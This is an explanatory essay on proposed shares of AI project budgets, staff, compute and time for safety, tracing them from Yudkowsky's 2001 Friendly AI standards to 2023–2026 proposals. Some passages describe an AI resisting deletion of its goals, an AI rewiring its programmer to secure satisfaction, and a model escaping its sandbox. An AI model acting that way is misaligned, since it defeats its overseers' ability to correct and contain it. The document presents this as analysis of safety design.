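# How much of an AI project's resources must go to safety: proposed thresholds and commitments

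## What does it mean to commit a share of an AI project to safety?

Since 2001, people who expect artificial intelligence to become very capable have argued over how much of an AI project's resources should go to making the system safe. The safety share is the fraction of a project's money, staff, computing power or time that goes to safety. A threshold is the minimum that someone asks a project to meet, usually a safety share but sometimes a set of safety features. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety. That year a group of prominent researchers also asked companies and public funders to commit a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

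Every such share is a fraction of some total, called the base. The base may be the research budget, the whole staff, or all of a company's compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems). Two promises of 20% can differ greatly if one has a much larger base than the other.

The meaning of "safety" varies too. The earliest proposals concerned Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used that term for AI systems that can make real-world plans and that benefit people without harming them. The definition covers systems far above the human level, so Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Later writers mostly speak of AI safety. *Mapping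 Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, limits "safe AI development" to building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accidents. Many people use "safety" more broadly, to include keeping a chatbot's answers decent and keeping hackers out.

There are reasons to expect a project to devote too few resources to safety if nobody asks for more. Safety work needs the same machines and people as capability work, which aims to make systems able to do more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the next model. The gains from capability work go largely to the company, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders. Yudkowsky put the stake at the future of humanity, which is far more than a company itself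 can lose. Competition adds to the pressure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that, without progress in safety research, developers must either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. Companies do have some motive of their own to invest in safety. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, but it did so after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

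### Money, staff, compute and time

The one-third proposal, which Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors addressed to both major technology companies and public funders, applies to money. A budget puts salaries, chips and outside contracts into one unit, and companies already keep budgets. But some costs are shared between safety and other work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", in a filing that Gan quotes, and divides it among research, model development, customers and internal use. To work out how much of the cost of that pool belongs to safety, an accountant must first find out what the chips were used for, so for that part of the budget, a money share depends on measuring compute. The safety share of spending can also rise without any additional safety work, for example if safety researchers' salaries double.

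Staff is easier to picture and, for outsiders, easier to estimate. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The count was generous in that it included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Anthropic nevertheless objected that the figure of 119 for its staff was too low, because safety was "not siloed into one function". The objection has some force, since an engineer who spends two days a week testing a model for dangerous behaviour may have no safety title, but the companies weakened it by declining to supply better numbers.

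Counting hours of work avoids the problem of job titles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* counts documented workweeks, and those in "Safety and Alignment" (alignment means making an AI's behaviour match human intentions) rose by 77% from January to September 2026. Part of the rise came from existing researchers shifting their effort, which a count of new hires would have missed. Calculating safety's share of all work from this increase would also require the starting number of safety workweeks and the total number of workweeks.

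Human hours are also a less complete measure now that AI agents do much of the work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If that figure is accurate, people account for about a quarter of the workdays. A company could assign nearly all of its agents to capability work and still report a tenth of its research staff on safety.

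A project's compute use includes its AI agents, which run on chips, and the experiments that people and agents start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow. In one week of July 2026, safety work took 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research may need less compute than training frontier models. A team that studies a model's internal workings, or debates what a good test would be, can do a lot with few chips, so a low compute share is weak evidence that a project neglects safety.

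Compute also produces little without people to use it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is of little use without researchers to decide what is worth running. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. If safety research followed the same equation, which nobody has shown, doubling its compute alone would raise its output by about 37%, doubling its labour alone would raise it by about 46%, and doubling both would double it. A developer that kept its compute commitment but understaffed its safety team would therefore waste much of that compute.

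The amount given to safety can also change greatly while the share stays constant. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. A steady 5% share would then give safety research twice as much compute after six months, but the compute for everything else would double too.

Committing time to safety can mean working hours or delay. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It also announced a 14-day wait before newly trained models are allowed to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Unlike a budget, a delay changes the order of events, giving safety work a chance to finish before the more capable system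 exists. Delay may help even if no money or chips are moved to safety work. Gan's model assumes that, at the starting allocation, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example when developers learn by watching models already in use. Slower capability research gives that learning more time to accumulate.

The length of a delay doesn't show how much safety work is done during it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that when Anthropic postponed its model by six weeks, it also moved more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects, and that most of those it had moved earlier came from the teams that train and run its models. How much a developer gives up by delaying depends on how close its competitors are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more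 than a few months apart. To express a delay as a share, one also has to choose a period to measure it against. Six weeks is about 12% of a year but nearly a quarter of a six-month development cycle.

### Promising an input or an outcome

An input commitment is a promise about what a project will put into safety, such as money, staff, compute or time. An outcome commitment is a promise about what the system or the project will achieve, for instance that no model will go on sale until it has passed a certain test. The public has reason to care about outcomes. A project could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous system, while another could spend 3% and happen to find the right method. Input commitments also encourage relabelling, since the easiest way to raise a safety share is to call more of the existing work safety.

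People choose inputs anyway because they can promise them before anyone knows what safety will require. To write a test that a model must pass, someone has to specify what the model may not do, how examiners will look for it and how much failure they will tolerate. Those answers are immature for the most serious risks. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) describes AI companies' if-then commitments as often "relatively vague" and short on justification. Under these commitments, a company promises particular protections if its models reach particular dangerous abilities. He defends them as first drafts that companies can try, find fault with and revise. He argues that research alone could easily take decades to bring the field to maturity. Developers can commit people and chips to working out a good test before they have one.

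Gan's model gives this reasoning some quantitative support. A planner in the model fixes constant shares of compute for safety, capability research and customers without knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. The versions differ in, for example, how productive safety work is and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the planner's ignorance adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, compared with the best constant shares for a planner who knew the truth. Where safety work does advance capability, the increase reaches 5.9 points in the paper's main case. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including risk levels that Gan took from another group's scenario. They suggest that uncertainty about how well safety research works is much less of a problem for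 an early input commitment than uncertainty about whether that research also advances capability.

Outcome commitments have their own weakness, which is that somebody must judge the outcome. Anthropic's six-week delay mixes the two kinds of commitment, because the company will extend it if the company itself is not satisfied with safety progress by January. Amodei has also called for the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Regulators would judge whether developers had met that outcome requirement.

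### One project with three safety shares

A hypothetical company shows how much a safety commitment depends on its wording. The company owns 12,000 chips. It uses 7,000 to serve customers and 5,000 for research and development, including 600 for safety experiments. It has 500 employees: 40 safety researchers, 70 moderators who keep its chatbot from giving abusive or illegal answers, 40 security engineers who protect its models from theft, and 350 others.

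| Resource | Base | What counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | All 12,000 chips | Safety research (600 chips) | 5% |
| Compute | The 5,000 research and development chips | Safety research (600 chips) | 12% |
| Staff | All 500 employees | Safety research, moderation and security (150 people) | 30% |

All three figures are true of the same company on the same day. The share rises from 5% to 12% only because the 12% figure leaves the customers' chips out of the base. The 30% figure measures staff instead of compute and also defines safety more broadly. Safety researchers make up 8% of the staff, and moderators and security engineers make up the other 22 points. If someone asked this company for "10% for safety" without specifying the measure, the company could pass or fail depending on which figure it chose. One figure can also change while another stays the same, without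 any decision about safety. If the chatbot becomes popular and the company buys another 7,000 chips to serve customers, safety's share of all compute falls from 5% to about 3%. Its share of research compute stays at 12%, and the same 600 chips run the same experiments.

Whether moderation and security should count toward the share is a substantive disagreement. There is a good case for counting security, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. But most companies would pay for moderators and security engineers anyway, to protect their sales and secrets. If a threshold is meant to produce more safety work than the market would, counting this work defeats the purpose.

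Published figures also vary with what counts as safety and which total it is measured against. In the July week when safety took 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, it took 12% of the portion used for work done with AI agents, Infobae reported. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a sample disclosure for an AI company in which research that does not advance capabilities takes 4% of all compute. Classifiers that watch for misuse by customers take another 4%, so including them doubles the safety share. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also makes the system safer, though they admit that a crisp line is hard to draw. OpenAI's new safety monitoring of its AI systems adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).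 A company that counted this overhead as safety would report a very different share from one that treated it as an ordinary part of running its models.

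## What did the first guidelines for friendly AI ask of a project?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the earliest detailed standards for making an AI project safe. SIAI listed features that an AI's design should have and tied each one to a stage of the AI's development. A project could meet the standards however much it spent, as long as it had each feature in place by the required stage.

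The standards appeared in two companion works of 2001. The *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* gave recommendations for developers, and Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* explained the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* presented the longer work, then still a draft, as the first specific proposal for the design of a benevolent AI. In April 2001 SIAI had no code and was begging for money to start writing some, according to *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, an excerpt from emails between McCullagh and Yudkowsky (2001).

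The text of the Guidelines is hard to find today, and the best evidence of their wording is Hibbard's (2003) *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. Hibbard referred to at least seven numbered design recommendations and quoted part of the fifth, which requires an AI to model the process that created it. He objected that terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" had no rigorous definition, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded that the theory was incomplete and added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. Neither man mentioned a minimum share of money, staff or time. The Guidelines may have contained a number that neither of them discussed, but the standards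 in *Creating Friendly AI* also concern features and stages.

### Why structure came before content

Yudkowsky expected the first AI smarter than humans to grow out of a "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. He thought its rise past human intelligence might take only weeks or hours. In such a "hard takeoff", programmers would have little time to repair a bad goal system.

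He divided the safety work into parts. Friendliness content is what programmers teach the AI about which actions are good. His working version was to cause no pain, death or alteration that people don't want, and to try to fulfil their requests. Friendliness structure is the design of the goal system that lets the AI accept corrections to its goals. He put structure first because he considered programmer error nearly certain, and an AI that accepts correction can recover from a mistake in its content that it might otherwise keep for good.

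The AI also needs to be able to learn the content of Friendliness. Yudkowsky thought this was probably a harder problem than structure, but that a project would have to solve it anyway, because an AI that couldn't learn concepts and skills in general would not be intelligent enough to need Friendliness. This view later contributed to his low estimate of the resources safety would require.

### The standards for non-profits and companies

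SIAI held itself to "supersaturated Friendliness", which meant giving an AI as much Friendliness structure and content as a mind of its intelligence could usefully represent, including material it would only need later. Developers were to add each feature at least two stages before it became essential. They were also to finish the last tenth of the functionality, even though it takes nine tenths of the effort. Yudkowsky thought this standard suited a non-profit that was deliberately trying to create a self-improving AI and had more freedom than a company to do work early.

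He asked less of companies. He thought the Friendliness a commercial AI needs depends on how well it can improve itself, its current and likely future intelligence, and its computing power. He recognised that a business might not want an ordinary tool to have a very cautious morality. For example, a company would not want a data-mining program to argue with the chief executive about layoffs because they might be unFriendly.

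Yudkowsky recommended two rules to companies that seriously believed their AI might one day surpass humans. The first was to build each structural feature "one step in advance", meaning one stage before programmers need it to keep guiding the AI's growth. For example, if the current version cannot understand changes to its own goals but the next version might, the company should give the current version the feature that makes the AI accept such changes. The second rule was a "90/10" policy for content.

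He did not think any commercial system of April 2001 threatened humanity. The company standard was mainly meant to keep later repairs possible. If all of an AI's goals derive from one explicit goal system, programmers can later turn some of them into independent drives, but gathering independent drives into one goal system would be much harder.

The company standard has two weaknesses. It applies only if the company believes its AI may surpass humans, and a company that wants to save effort has a motive to believe otherwise. Its safety margin of one stage may also be very short. Yudkowsky wrote that a hard takeoff becomes possible when an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its code, however much Friendliness content it has. In a takeoff that lasts hours, an AI could pass through several stages before anyone installed the next feature. He advised developers in general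 to "oversolve" the problem and win with plenty of safety margin, which is hard to reconcile with a margin of one stage. He later became stricter and wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to do the job.

### What the 90/10 rule means

Yudkowsky's 90/10 rule asked companies to implement the 10% of Friendliness content that accounts for 90% of its functionality. Both percentages refer to this content, not to the share of a project's money or time that goes to safety.

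Suppose a company would need 1,000 hours to teach its AI all the content it could use, with each tenth taking 100 hours. Under the rule, the company would find the most useful tenth and spend 100 hours on it, which would give the AI 90% of the functionality. A non-profit aiming at supersaturated Friendliness would spend another 900 hours on the remaining 10% of functionality. Each of those 900 hours would add about 0.011 percentage points, 1/81 of the 0.9 points added by each of the first 100.

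The resulting safety share depends on the size of the whole project. 100 hours of content are 5% of the total if the company spends 2,000 hours on the AI, but only 0.1% if it spends 100,000. Work on structure would add to the share in both cases, and the 90/10 rule doesn't limit that work.

Stopping at 90% makes sense for most software because users can put up with a few missing functions, but for safety it depends on what the missing tenth contains. The rare situations that take most of the effort to cover might include the ones in which an error kills people. Developers also have to know in advance which tenth of the content is the useful one. To reduce the first danger, Yudkowsky also required that an AI already have the structure or content that prevents a disastrous mistake by the time it becomes able to make one. He also relied on structure to let the AI correct gaps later. A company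 that follows the 90/10 rule for content but neglects structure therefore loses most of the protection that made the rule acceptable.

### The three structural features

An AI can have a reason to resist correction without any survival instinct or dislike of its makers. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that has three goals and is certain that all three are right. Its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI agrees, its future self will pursue only the other two. The AI refuses because that outcome is worse when judged by its present goals.

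**External reference semantics** removes this reason. Under this design, the AI treats its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, namely what Friendliness really is. What programmers tell it counts as evidence. Suppose that the AI is 90% sure that its third goal is right, and believes that programmers delete 95% of wrong goals but only 5% of right ones. When it learns that they want to delete the third goal, its confidence in that goal should fall to about 32%, by Bayes' rule for updating probabilities:

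0.90 × 0.05 ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Keeping the goal would now probably make the AI less Friendly, so it has a reason to accept the deletion.

Attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If certain events can raise or lower the strength of a goal, the AI may start to pursue those events instead. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that concludes its real goal is to make its programmer satisfied with the goal system, and so proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. To avoid this, the AI must understand the programmer's words as evidence about Friendliness, which would stay the same even if the programmer were rewired.

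**Shaper/anchor semantics** concerns where the programmers' own views come from. A "shaper" is anything that produces or changes a moral conclusion, such as a belief in equality. An "anchor" is something the AI has learned but whose causes it does not fully know. The AI can investigate an anchor to find the shapers behind it. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where political parties fight over which side of the road cars should use, although both want fewer accidents. If programmers there told an AI to send cars to the left because they wrongly thought it safer, an AI that had learned only the instruction would keep doing so. An AI with shaper/anchor semantics could find both the wish to prevent accidents and the factual error behind the instruction. It would keep the wish, correct the error and recommend driving on the right.

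**Causal validity semantics** extends correction to the AI's whole design. The AI understands that people intended the process that created it to go a certain way, and that it may have gone wrong. Yudkowsky compared this to typing "friendly" and getting "frqendly". A typist who sees the "q" may check whether the new spelling is better, but restores the intended word unless there is a specific reason to prefer the new one. Similarly, an AI should treat a bug in its code, or a bad idea in the design of its goal system, as a disturbance that made what its makers built differ from what they intended. If they later decided that giving it causal validity semantics was a mistake, it should help them replace that too.

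This feature also prepares the AI for what Yudkowsky called a philosophical crisis, in which it discovers an error that undermines nearly everything its programmers have taught it. For example, it might catch them lying about something basic to its goals, and then it could no longer rely on their assurance that they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky's remedy was the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Since the AI's purpose came from humans, it could not dismiss all human thinking as worthless and still treat some other purpose as valid. He admitted that the rule cannot explain where the first valid cause came from, and that he was still "slightly shaky" about how to fill this gap.

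When these features become necessary depends on what the AI can do, so a project cannot tell from its schedule or budget when to add them.

| Structural feature | When the AI needs it |
|---|---|
| External reference semantics | It can resist changes to its goals, or realise that preventing changes would serve them |
| Shaper/anchor semantics | It makes decisions that depend on where the programmers' knowledge of Friendliness comes from |
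| Causal validity semantics | It can conceive of a philosophical crisis that would have bad effects; the full version is due when it understands its own architecture |
| All of these, with well-understood shapers and successful tests | It has any real general intelligence |

Yudkowsky thought that developers could add external reference semantics to any existing AI whose goals they had stated explicitly. The later features are harder to build early. Causal validity semantics requires an AI that already knows that it has code and where it came from, so developers have to add this feature after the AI learns this and before the AI can suffer a dangerous philosophical crisis. Shapers raise a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky expected a young AI's attempts at philosophy to be useless, or right only by coincidence, and its philosophy might still be unreliable when a hard takeoff first became possible.

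Yudkowsky's answer to that problem was a "controlled ascent", in which programmers ask the AI to delay a hard takeoff while they catch up, according to *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the book. He wanted the delay to be short compared with the usual gaps between competing projects, so that a careless rival would not overtake. To meet the standard, a project therefore needs time as well as features.

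### How much work would this take?

Yudkowsky predicted that even an all-out attempt to build a self-improving AI would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If the rest took 100,000 hours, Friendliness would take at most 10,000 of the 110,000 total. Safety's share would therefore be at most 1/11, or about 9%. A much smaller share, such as about 1%, would also fit the prediction.

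The 9% was Yudkowsky's forecast of what the job would require, not an amount he asked projects to spend. A project that spent 9% without building the features would have failed his standard.

His reasons were that there "isn't that much to be done" compared with everything else general intelligence requires, and that safety could use abilities the project had to build anyway. Once an AI can learn, he argued, teaching it Friendliness is in most respects like teaching it any other skill, and the structure that makes it want to learn is a limited piece of design. He concluded that a project that ignored Friendliness would gain little speed over its competitors, and that differences in funding or talent would matter much more.

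The prediction was based only on theory. Shortly before April 2001, Yudkowsky had reached a central conclusion about causal validity semantics that he called "still very tentative". The estimate also covers only the effort of implementing the structure and supplying the content. He treated the difficulty of inventing a workable theory separately, and thought that Friendliness might require great depth of understanding even compared with AI itself. Two years later, he told Hibbard that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method, even with their full cooperation and "substantial amounts of time". If that study and research count as safety work, the share could be well above 9%.

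A share of programmer-hours may also differ greatly from a share of compute. Yudkowsky discussed a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of an AI's inputs and hardware that would let people reconstruct everything the AI had done. Checking the AI's whole history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it first ran. A project that did this once would devote half of the combined computing to safety, even if its programmers spent less than 9% of their hours on safety. He considered the recorder useful but affordable only for very well-funded projects, and suggested frequent snapshots and readable summaries of the AI's thoughts as a cheaper substitute.

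### When safety could become the largest cost

Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI requires. Developers could then search for a good design through directed evolution, in which a computer produces many variants of a program, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats the process with them. People would no longer have to work out how the AI should think. He expected Friendliness to be somewhat harder to achieve this way, and believed that Friendliness content could take more of the programmers' effort than anything else.

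Safety's share of the work can rise steeply even if the safety work grows only moderately. For example, a hand-written AI might take 100,000 programmer-hours, plus 8,000 for Friendliness, so that safety's share is about 7%. With abundant computing power, using evolution could cut the ordinary work to 5,000 hours, while the work on Friendliness rises to 12,000. Safety would then take 71% of the hours, mostly because the other work shrank.

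This reverses Yudkowsky's conclusion about competition. A project that skipped Friendliness would now save most of its labour and finish well ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects and all of them happened to care about Friendliness, but not if there were a hundred.

Yudkowsky also expected the world to move in this direction, because more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make it easier to make an AI Friendly. In his reply to Hibbard, he wrote that people with enough computing power might "brute-force" AI without understanding it, but that nobody could brute-force Friendliness. The 9% ceiling therefore applies only after AI becomes feasible and before computing power becomes so plentiful that design hardly matters. This was one reason he wanted developers to work on Friendly AI early.

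### From hand-written AI to trained models

Much of the 2001 proposal assumes that people write an AI's goals by hand. Today's developers choose a network, training data and a way of scoring outputs, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers to improve the scores. The resulting model's goals are not written in its code, so developers cannot add external reference semantics by editing that code. They can train the model to accept correction and test whether it does, but a model may behave well in a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

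Yudkowsky's list of assumptions that make Friendliness harder included an AI whose thinking is so opaque that it could probably hide unFriendly thoughts. Opacity could also give programmers longer to correct an AI, because a neural network that does not understand its own workings may lack the skill to rewrite its goal system completely. That advantage would disappear if the network learned to modify itself or to train its successor.

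Yudkowsky's argument about resistance to correction doesn't depend on how the AI got its goals. A trained model that pursued fixed goals, and could foresee that retraining would change them, would have the same reason to resist as the AI with three goals. The if-then commitments that Karnofsky defends also tie safeguards to abilities, though Yudkowsky's one-step rule would require a company to finish the promised protections a stage earlier.

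The 90/10 rule is harder to apply to language models. A model trained on a large part of human writing already contains a great deal of information about what people consider good, which supports his view that much of the content would come with general learning. But having that information doesn't make a model act on it, and developers have no list of content from which to pick the most useful tenth.

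The 9% estimate applies least well to today's methods, because it assumed that people would design the AI. Training usually adjusts one network, whereas evolution selects among many, but in both cases people specify the score and a computer searches for the mechanism. In that respect today's methods are closer to Yudkowsky's exception than to his main case, though they don't fully match it, because companies still employ thousands of people to make models more capable. The share of staff or compute that companies now give to safety can't test his estimate, because it reflects what they chose to allocate rather than how much work would be enough.

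Yudkowsky expected safety's share of human effort to grow if machines took over the work of building AI while people still had to supply its values. AI agents may bring that exception closer. If they now take over capability work faster than safety work, then by his reasoning safety will need a larger share of the remaining human hours, and a developer that kept it at 9% could be doing much less than required.

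## What shares have been proposed since, and on what grounds?

Yudkowsky's figure of less than a tenth was a forecast of how much work safety would need. Since 2023, researchers have instead demanded minimum shares, mostly between a fifth and a third, but few have explained how they chose their numbers.

In the best-known demand, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, came out on 24 October 2023, a week before the international AI Safety Summit (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, titled *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which kept the same fraction.

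The proposed share applies only to the R&D budget. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI R&D and another $15 billion on serving customers would have to spend $3.3 billion on safety, or 13% of its total spending.

Nineteen scientists and policy experts from China and the West published a similar demand on 31 October 2023, after meeting near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley helped to organise. Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The signatories considered safety a global public good. Companies tend to underfund such goods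 because competitors and the public benefit without paying. Six of the 19, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had also co-written the October paper, so the two demands are not independent.

Neither text defines safety. Bengio and colleagues came closest by listing research problems, which include stopping capable systems from exploiting weak oversight, making them reliable in new situations, understanding their inner workings and detecting dangerous abilities early. The list also includes reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect, so it covers more than preventing a loss of control. Paying people to moderate a chatbot is not on the list, but a company could argue that it belongs under "ethical use".

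The Oxford signatories left out ethical use. In the English version of their statement, they ask developers to spend a third on "AI safety", while in the Chinese version the third is for AI safety research. A company could more easily count its moderators or routine security toward that third under the English wording.

### Where one third comes from

Bengio and colleagues described a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the rest goes to capability work, safety gets half as much as capability, which is comparable if the word means roughly the same order of magnitude. The two would get equal amounts if another third of the budget went to work that is neither, such as designing an app's interface, but Bengio and colleagues did not make that argument.

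Parity, or equal funding for safety and capabilities, would give safety half of a budget spent only on those two. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a higher ratio than one third, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. The one-third figure may have been a compromise, since the paper's 24 authors called their work a consensus paper. One could defend parity on the ground that nobody knows whether making AI safe is harder than making it capable, though two problems can be equally poorly understood and still cost different amounts to solve.

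Neither version of the paper contains a calculation that leads to one third. For the sentence containing the demand, the *Science* version cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning. It argues for starting safety research early, partly because engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. It also warns that competition can push companies into shortcuts, and gives the example of Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. These are good reasons to spend more on safety than companies would choose to on their own, but they don't support any particular fraction. If anything, the 75% figure favours spending heavily at the start of a project over spending a constant third throughout.

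In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues added an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. This is evidence of neglect, although a count of papers is a rough guide to spending and misses research that companies don't publish. It also can't show whether a funder should devote 10%, a third or half of its resources to safety.

One third therefore looks most like a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option people settle on because it stands out. The best argument for such a number, which critics can fairly call arbitrary, is that competing companies may each be willing to spend more on safety if the others do, but they can't coordinate on "much more". A simple fraction is specific enough for them to agree on and easy for the public to remember.

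For that reply to work, the number must be close enough to right that the benefit of agreeing on it outweighs the error, and everyone must measure the same thing. One third is easy to remember, but the proposal largely fails to meet the second condition because it does not define safety.

Anthropic used 6% of its R&D compute for safety in one week of July 2026. If its R&D money were split the same way, raising safety's share to a third within the same budget would require cutting all other R&D spending by 29%. Anthropic could avoid those cuts by raising safety spending nearly eightfold, which would increase its whole R&D budget by 41%.

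Once a company has reached the threshold, it must spend another $1 on safety for every further $2 it spends on other research, so the rule works like a 50% surcharge on capability research. Bengio and colleagues compared developers who neglect safety to factories that dump waste in rivers, and a surcharge is a common remedy for pollution. But to justify 50% in particular, they would have needed to estimate the expected harm from each dollar of capability research.

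### From budgets to compute

In June 2024 Hinton proposed that companies use 20–30% of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). His reason was uncertainty. He saw a 50% chance that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years, and pointed out that nobody has experience dealing with anything more intelligent than humans. This is a reason to run many experiments, but it doesn't explain why they should take 20–30% of computing resources rather than 10%.

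Hinton's range is below one third, but it covers less, because research on bias would no longer count. It may also be a share of a larger base, since a company's total compute includes the chips that serve customers. Gan reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research accounted for exactly 73% and serving customers for the rest, Hinton's range would equal 27–41% of research compute, with one third near the middle.

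The proposals of 2026 mostly aim to slow capability research as well as fund safety. In an open letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests that the law could require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Developers could also donate the safety compute to non-profits.

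These two minimums leave only 5% for capability research. Safety would get five times as much compute as capability research, or 83% of all research compute, whereas under the one-third proposal it could get half as much money as capability research. The group described its ideas as tentative and gave both minimums as examples.

Dean and Larsen, who also write for the AI Futures Project, prefer capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute to setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that this cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year if it began in January 2027. In their example, which uses a somewhat looser limit, capability research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. That other research would then make up 37% of research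 compute instead of 6%, passing one third without anyone setting a safety share.

A cap has a more definite rationale than a floor, because a forecaster can at least estimate how long it would delay AI progress. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that may be wrong, and Dean and Larsen think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to set up a more durable policy. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, mentions a 10% cap on AI R&D compute, but only as an example of a limit that applies regardless of the measured risk.

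Other proposals make the shift of resources conditional and leave its size open. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that governments define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers cross that line, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The paper's recommendations are meant to impose little burden if the feared risks never appear. A permanent one-third minimum would do badly by that standard, since companies would have to meet it whether or not the risks appeared. A conditional rule avoids this problem, but it works only if someone recognises the danger early enough for safety research to produce results, which may take years.

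### Borrowing a share from nuclear power

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) asks companies to give safety 25% of their compute by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as AI improves further. The index combines many tests of AI into one scale. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where, according to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs, a range with a midpoint of 25%.

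The post also compares the damage that nuclear accidents and AI can do. It puts the cost of Chernobyl at $700 billion and that of the most damaging AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, it is about 147 times greater at 205 than at 169. An attack that costs $4.5 billion at 169 would then cost about $660 billion at 205, close to the Chernobyl figure. This result depends almost entirely on the doubling assumption, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate.

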